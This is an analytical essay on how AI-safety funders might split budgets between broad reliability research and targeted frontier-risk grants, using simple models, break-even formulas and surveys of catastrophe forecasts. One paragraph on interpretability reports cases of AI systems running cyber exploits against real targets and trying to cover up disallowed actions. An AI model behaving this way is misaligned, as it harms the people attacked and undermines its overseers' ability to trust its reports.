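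A simple way to model caution is to give the better outcome less weight than its probability. In the example above, putting everything into targeted grants has a 70% chance of achieving 100 units and a 30% chance of achieving none. A funder who squares the probability values this at 49 units. An even split achieves 50 for certain, so this funder would choose it, giving up 20 units of expected good. A slightly less cautious funder would put everything into targeted grants.

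This kind of caution protects the funder from having achieved nothing. The people at risk care whether a catastrophe happens, and one fund's steady record matters little to them. Someone who is cautious on their behalf should worry most that the continuity assumption is false, because the reliability work companies already do would then give little protection, and that is a reason for more targeted work.

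The last argument is about fairness. Karnofsky imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that anyone with vastly more than the others should put some of it into the others' causes. By his rough estimate, a rich person who kept the agreement would achieve half as much by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal. Coefficient Giving now relies most on a related claim, that some values can't be measured on a common scale. It therefore divides money among four worldviews, which focus on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals, largely according to how credible it finds each one.

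Fairness between worldviews does little to justify broad grants from a frontier-risk budget. People who disagree about whether today's methods will work on stronger systems disagree about a fact, and may want the same outcome. Fairness could support a separate budget for people harmed by present AI systems, if a large funder finds the worldview that prioritises them credible. Even then, Karnofsky suggested that an agreement between worldviews might favour neglected areas, and much reliability research isn't neglected.

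### A square-root model

Diminishing returns are therefore the main reason to mix the two kinds of grant, and a simple model gives a sense of how much mixing they justify. A funder divides a budget $B$ into $b$ for broad grants and $t$ for targeted ones. Its credence in the continuity assumption, meaning the probability it assigns to it, is $q$. Broad grants pay off only if the assumption is true and targeted grants only if it is false. The payoffs are equal, and each is the square root of the money spent. The expected good is then

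$$q\sqrt{b} + (1-q)\sqrt{t}, \qquad b + t = B$$

At the best split, the last dollar does the same expected good in either place:

$$\frac{q}{2\sqrt{b}} = \frac{1-q}{2\sqrt{t}}$$

It follows that $b/t = q^2/(1-q)^2$, which makes the broad share

$$\frac{b}{B} = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$$

At $q = 0.3$, the ideal broad share is 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. A funder with $100 million would put $15.5 million into broad grants and expect to do about 9% more good than with targeted grants alone. If returns were constant, each broad dollar would be worth 0.3 and each targeted dollar 0.7, so the ideal broad share would be zero, as Landsburg would predict.

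| Credence in continuity | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Ten times the money does twice the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% | 36% |

The last column uses Karnofsky's guess, under which returns diminish faster than a square root. Even then, a low credence justifies only a small share for broad grants.

Other people's spending can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose the funder has $100 million and others already spend $50 million on broad work. At a credence of 30%, the ideal broad total is about $23 million of the combined $150 million. Others already spend more than twice that, so the funder should put its entire budget into targeted work. It would need a credence above 41% to justify any broad funding. At 30%, it should stop making broad grants once others spend about $18 million on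 broad work.

The same ratio applies to the whole field. Manifund expected frontier-risk funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If all of that went to targeted work, further broad grants would be a mistake at this credence once everyone else spent $340 million on broad research. Companies and science agencies probably spend more than that on reliability.

Other funders' spending counts in this way only if it buys the same kind of research. A company that fixes its chatbot's factual errors isn't paying for the hospital study that no company wants to fund. Two funders might also each leave a project to the other, so that neither pays for it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay on how much to pay for reductions in risk, warns that using other funders as a benchmark can lead to this game of chicken.

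Several of the model's simplifications make broad grants look better than they should. For example, a control evaluation could still be useful if the continuity assumption were true. If targeted grants were fully effective either way, the ideal broad share at $q = 0.3$ would fall from 16% to 8%. If, instead, broad grants achieved only half as much when the assumption was true as targeted grants did when it was false, the share would fall to 4%. No one knows precisely how effective either kind of grant would be. The *Thresholds* essay estimates that technical AI safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk it removes, a nearly 700-fold range.

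The model also overstates the case for targeted grants, because it leaves out direct value and recruitment. The probability of catastrophe would multiply both payoffs equally, so it affects the split only if a funder counts such direct benefits.

The model also leaves out projects that pay off under both views. With constant returns and $q = 0.3$, a project that did 75% as much good as the ideal grant under either view would beat a purely targeted one in expectation, 75% to 70%. Some research on monitoring AI agents may be like this. A funder that can find such projects has less need to divide its budget.

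### What separates a hedge from drift?

A funder that hedges picks grants because they would be useful if its main view were wrong. It also decides how much of its budget to spend on that protection and checks how much others already provide. When money drifts, nobody has done any of these things, so a robotics grant could be a hedge for one funder and drift for another.

Whether Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the NSF programme was a sensible size as a hedge depends heavily on whether it led NSF to contribute its own money. The grant was about 7% of the funder's AI safety grants for 2022. In the square-root model, that is the right share for broad research at a credence of about 22%, provided no one else was funding it. But NSF planned to contribute $15 million itself. If NSF would have done so anyway, its contribution alone exceeded the ideal total for broad research, even at a credence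 of 30%. If Open Philanthropy's grant prompted the contribution, the ideal share of its budget at a 30% credence rises to 42%, because each dollar it gave funded four dollars of research.

Drift can still lead to a mix near the right one by luck. This table shows the expected good that a funder with $100 million adds, as a percentage of the most it could add, when $q = 0.3$ and returns grow with the square root of spending.

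| Share that goes to broad work | If nobody else funds broad work | If others spend $50 million on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% | 98% | 99% |
| 16% | 100% | 96% |
| 30% | 98% | 92% |
| 50% | 93% | 83% |
| 75% | 80% | 68% |

In the model, when nobody else funds broad work, spending any share up to 52% on it does at least as well as spending nothing on it. A funder whose money has drifted slightly toward broad work may therefore do better than one who funds none. When others already fund plenty of broad work, any drift makes the outcome worse, but a small drift makes it only slightly worse.

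This overstates the value of drift, because it assumes that the drifted money buys research that would help with advanced systems if the continuity assumption were true. Nobody selected the research for that, and some of the money will go to projects like the NSF-funded study of welfare algorithms, which would probably do little under either view. If only a quarter of the drifted money buys relevant work, a 16% drift does barely better than no drift, even with no other funders. Drifted money also tends to follow established researchers into established fields, where other funding is easiest to find, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic.

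Drift also does not respond to evidence. If a run of failed methods cut a funder's credence from 0.3 to 0.1, its ideal broad share would drop from 16% to about 1%. A funder with a planned hedge would know which grants to stop renewing, but one that had never noticed the drift would keep renewing them.

A funder that finds 15% of its grants have drifted can still correct this by asking which of them it would have chosen as a hedge, keeping those and letting the others lapse. Because grantmakers' time is scarce, it may also decide not to police drift of a few per cent.

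### Anthropic's portfolio of scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes an early public example of a portfolio planned around this kind of uncertainty. The company thought making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it planned for three broad scenarios.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic hoped to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing safety techniques are largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption | Faster beneficial uses, less near-term harm, perhaps help for policymakers |
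| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Safer ways to train powerful systems, and ways to identify their risks |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control systems much more capable than themselves | Evidence that safety techniques fail, and a warning to the world |

The optimistic scenario resembles a world where the continuity assumption is true. Anthropic thought that what it called alignment capabilities, meaning methods for training better-behaved models, would matter most if safety proved tractable. These methods include RLHF and Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles. The harder the problem, the more the company would depend on "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. It called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and thought it might be the best hope in moderately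 hard scenarios.

This was a hedge in that Anthropic chose work for its value under different views. But it concentrated on the intermediate scenarios, where it expected research to make the most difference, as someone maximising expected good would. It also expected universities and civil society groups to do some of the research needed in an optimistic world. It published no probabilities for the scenarios and no budget shares, so outsiders can't judge the size of any bet. Because better-behaved models also sell better, outsiders can't tell how much of the work on training methods was meant as protection and how much the business needed anyway.

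Anthropic promised to adjust the portfolio quickly as it learned which scenario was real. But it said the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so it should act as though a pessimistic scenario was still possible until it had enough evidence against one.

Interpretability was the big, risky bet, but the team has since moved towards work that produces useful results within 18 months, partly in response to events. Lindsey cites cases in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. His team has put significant effort into finding out why. Anthropic promised this kind of adjustment in 2023, but it leaves less effort for the original goal of fully understanding neural networks, which might matter most if the problem turns out to be very hard.

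Nanda and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar move, said they now choose problems partly by what their team is better placed to do than others. An outside funder can choose its hedge the same way. If two leading company teams have scaled back the same long-term bet, a philanthropist's money probably achieves more there than it did in 2023, and more than it would on reliability work that companies are expanding.

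Anthropic has also made some of its plans easier to check. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence" of success, and reported reaching the goal on 6 October. But a dated goal doesn't show what share of the safety budget it used, and Anthropic judged this result itself.

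Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who considers the problems AI poses difficult but within reach of the company's methods (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). If they are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. This roughly matches the focus on intermediate scenarios that Anthropic described in 2023, so a funder who takes the pessimistic scenarios more seriously would have to fund protection against them elsewhere.

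## Which risk estimates make each position reasonable?

The square-root model left out how a broad grant benefits patients and customers today. Once a funder counts those benefits, the targeted grant does more good than the broad one only if the probability of catastrophe is above a break-even point.

### The break-even formula

Take two grants of the same size. Let $P$ be the probability of an AI catastrophe and $L$ the loss it would cause, in dollars. The targeted grant removes a small fraction $r$ of the risk, so it prevents an expected loss of $rPL$. The broad grant prevents $t$ times as much, where $t$ is transfer. It also has an ordinary benefit $B$, of which only the share $k$, its additionality, counts. The grants do equal good when

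$$kB + t\,rPL = rPL$$

and solving for $P$ gives the break-even probability:

$$P^* = \frac{kB}{(1-t)\,r\,L}$$

If the two grants differ in additionality, $t$ has to be transfer multiplied by the ratio of their additionalities, as in the formula for the relative effect of a broad dollar.

The formula ignores the targeted grant's ordinary benefits, such as when a control evaluation also helps a company defend against hackers. These benefits should be subtracted from $kB$, which lowers the break-even point.

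The invented hospital project from earlier cost $500,000 and saved four lives on average. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so $B$ is $40 million. If there was an even chance that somebody else would have done the work, $kB$ is $20 million. Suppose also that transfer is 0.2, that $500,000 of targeted research removes one millionth of the risk, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of world output. Then

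$$P^* = \frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.8 \times 10^{-6} \times \$100\text{ trillion}} = \frac{20}{80} = 25\%$$

Changing one value at a time moves the answer a long way.

| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Loss ten times larger ($1,000 trillion) | 2.5% |
| $kB$ of $4 million (additionality of 0.1) | 5% |
| Transfer of 0.8 | 100% |

With a transfer of 0.8, the targeted grant only draws level if catastrophe is certain.

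The weakest input is $r$, because nobody can observe a risk falling by a millionth. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives a median estimate for technical safety research of about $27 million per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. It suggests enthusiastically funding anything that costs less than about $5.4 million for the same reduction and rejecting anything that costs more than about $3 billion. At a 25% risk, the hypothetical targeted grant works out at $200 million, which is poor but below the rejection threshold. If the grant matched the median estimate, $r$ would be about 7.5 in a million and the break-even probability would fall to roughly 3%.

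### Results that arrive too late

Delay lowers transfer when timelines are short. Suppose the targeted grant takes two years to pay off. The broad one takes ten, because somebody has to carry the method over from hospitals to frontier AI. If dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in each year that they haven't yet arrived, with a median wait of $M$ years, the chance that they are still to come after $d$ years is $2^{-d/M}$. The broad grant's extra eight years reduce transfer to

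$$t' = t \times 2^{-8/M}$$

| Median wait | Transfer that survives the delay | Break-even if $t$ was 0.2 | Break-even if $t$ was 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| 7 years | 45% | 22% | 31% |
| 24 years | 79% | 24% | 55% |

Timelines therefore matter a great deal to someone who expects high transfer, but hardly at all to someone who expects little. Holding $r$ fixed in the table makes targeted grants look slightly better than they are, because some of their results would also come too late if timelines are short.

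### What forecasters expect

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety who were attending a summit on the subject estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, the same as the invented break-even probability, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. They also estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2033.

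A larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is less alarmed. It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurately predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid.

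The panel's timelines are also longer. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel defines AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. That definition sets a higher standard of quality than the leaders' did, but theirs included physical jobs, so definitions probably explain only part of the 17-year gap.

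The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is still widely quoted. Its 169 forecasters argued in teams and wrote out their reasoning, with rewards for accuracy and persuasiveness. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For the loss of a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13% and 12%, respectively.

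The other is the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The median probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the mean was 14% to 19%. A funder who trusted every respondent equally should use the mean, because expected loss rises in proportion to $P$ and the mean gives full weight to the few very high estimates.

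Both exercises predate most of the AI systems now in use, and some prominent researchers have since given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano gave no number but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

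Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. That fairly describes all these forecasts, including the low ones. But a funder who refuses to name a probability still has to choose between the two grants, and that choice implies a probability.

### Who answers, and what counts as a catastrophe

Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have already decided that the risk deserves their careers, and this kind of selection can have a very large effect on risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a question adapted from the 2023 survey before hearing anything, gave an average of about 50%. The researchers' median on the original question was 5%. A small change in wording and two years of AI progress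 may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Selection can also lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Estimates depend on wording even within one survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%, even though this is a special case of the first scenario and can't be more likely. Timelines were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. Researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away on average, while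 the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

Track records don't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the 2026 panel may be making the same mistake. Its median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. That is a reason to treat 2050 as late, but accurate forecasts about software tasks don't imply accurate forecasts about extinction.

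The biggest differences come from what counts as a catastrophe. Measured in lives, the hospital grant saves two after adjusting for additionality. The invented $100 trillion loss equals 10 million lives at $10 million each, far short of extinction. The table keeps transfer at 0.2 and $r$ at one in a million, and uses each definition's minimum death toll as the loss.

| What counts | Deaths | Break-even probability | Published estimates |
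|---|---|---|---|
| A major harm event | 50 | Above 100% | 62% by 2050 (2026 panel, experts) |
| Catastrophic harm in one risk area | 1 million | Above 100% | At least 10% in five years, for 18 of 24 areas |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 800 million | 0.3% | 2% to 10% by 2100 (2026 panel, experts) |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 0.03% | 0.38% and 3% by 2100 (2022 tournament) |

The estimates in the second row come from 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their definition, like the 2026 panel's harm event, includes a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths. Some of the highest published probabilities therefore concern harms too small to justify the targeted grant in this example. A grant aimed at one kind of cyberattack might remove much more than a millionth of that risk, so it could plausibly break even.

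For extinction, even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than ten times the break-even probability. At that value of $r$, the same grant is better whether the risk is 0.38% or 25%. If targeted research is a hundred times less effective, the break-even probability rises to about 3%. Forecasters fall on both sides of that figure, so the better grant depends on whose estimate is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a disagreement among 22 people. The concerned experts put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

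The leaders' 25% estimate doesn't fit in the table. The question they answered named no cause, so the figure also covers nuclear war and pandemics. It includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, a loss that counting deaths doesn't measure. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment.

### Is money still the scarce resource?

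The argument that this spending is waste depends on frontier-risk money being scarce, and the same 59 leaders' answers give that limited support. Asked to name up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked 10th. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Those at the summit also broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent rather than funding. They met in February, before Coefficient Giving's large commitments later that year.

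If the field is short of people, spending another $500,000 on targeted research buys less additional work than the amount suggests. Suppose half of each new targeted grant only raises the salaries of researchers who were already in the field. Then $r$ halves, and the break-even probability in the first example doubles from 25% to 50%. A broad grant may also draw fewer researchers away from alignment, since it can fund people who would never have worked on it, such as a robotics professor.

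This weakens the case against broad grants, but the leaders wanted more advocacy and governance, not robotics. If a dollar spent there removes more risk than a dollar of technical research, the formula should use that higher $r$, which lowers the break-even probability again. Technical research may also rank low for extra money because it already gets a lot. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

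The views of AI researchers in general are even harder to cite in support of one side. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but the definition they saw included formal verification and work on interpretability to improve robustness. Grace and colleagues added reducing bias in AI models as an example for some respondents, and this made no detectable difference to the answers. Most respondents called alignment an important problem, and most thought it harder than other AI problems, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

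The 2022 superforecasters are a better example for critics of drift. They thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction, but when they divided a hypothetical extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among existential risks, they gave AI the largest share. They seem to have thought AI risk was underfunded for its size. However, they were comparing AI only with other existential risks, not with causes such as hospitals, and when they divided $50 billion from scratch after the tournament, the largest share went to nuclear risk.

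### An economist's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much a country should spend on the problem in total. He starts from the same $10 million value of life, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. His main results give no weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to future generations.

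In Jones's model, extinction risk starts at $\delta_0$ and money can remove at most a share $\varphi$ of it. Spending one full year of GDP removes a share $\xi$ of that removable part. If total spending is $G$ years of GDP, the remaining risk is

$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi(1-\xi)^G\right]$$

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, $\varphi$ and $\xi$ both at one half, and ten years before the danger arrives. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was low and the spending ineffective. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Manifund expected frontier-risk funders to give $1.85 billion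 in 2026, which is about 0.006% of American GDP.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending. With the full cost included and everything else unchanged, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the median answer to two of the three extinction questions in the 2023 survey, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Very large spending can therefore still be justified, but only at a higher risk than Jones says.

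The model also gives a value for $r$. At Jones's baseline, the first $500,000 removes about six billionths of the risk. With 8 billion lives at stake and a transfer of 0.2, the hospital grant then breaks even with targeted research if the chance of extinction is 5–6%. The true break-even chance is probably lower, because his numbers describe an effort costing trillions of dollars, and the best early projects should reduce risk more per dollar.

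In his *Discussion* of Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts the survey estimates behind it and asks what the money would buy. The second doubt is more serious for a grant-maker, because Jones has a single category called mitigation and his result can't show whether safer robots belong in it. Lashkari also suggests that a society that dislikes uncertainty might plan for the worst probability in the plausible range. A funder who did that with the 0.12% and 20% from the adversarial collaboration would act on the 20%.

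### Which beliefs support which grant

The table below uses the hospital example again, with $B$ at $40 million, $r$ at one in a million and $L$ at $100 trillion. Only the product of $r$ and $L$ matters, so the results would be the same if the loss were the extinction of 8 billion people and $500,000 removed a little over a billionth of the risk. Someone who thinks targeted research removes much more of the risk than that should choose it in every row.

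A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% can reasonably favour the broad grant if today's methods carry over well and there are decades for that to happen. If the median wait is three years, the same pessimist should favour the targeted grant. An optimist who puts the chance at 2% will usually prefer the hospital study. But even the optimist should choose the targeted grant if the broad money would go to fixing a chatbot's factual errors, because the developer would almost certainly fix them anyway and the money would add almost no ordinary benefit or effective transfer.

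| Chance of catastrophe | Transfer, after additionality but before delay | Additionality of the broad grant | Median wait for dangerous systems | Break-even probability | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7 years | 22% | Targeted |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24 years | 55% | Broad |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 years | 23% | Targeted |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 24 years | 24% | Broad |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 24 years | 0.8% | Targeted |
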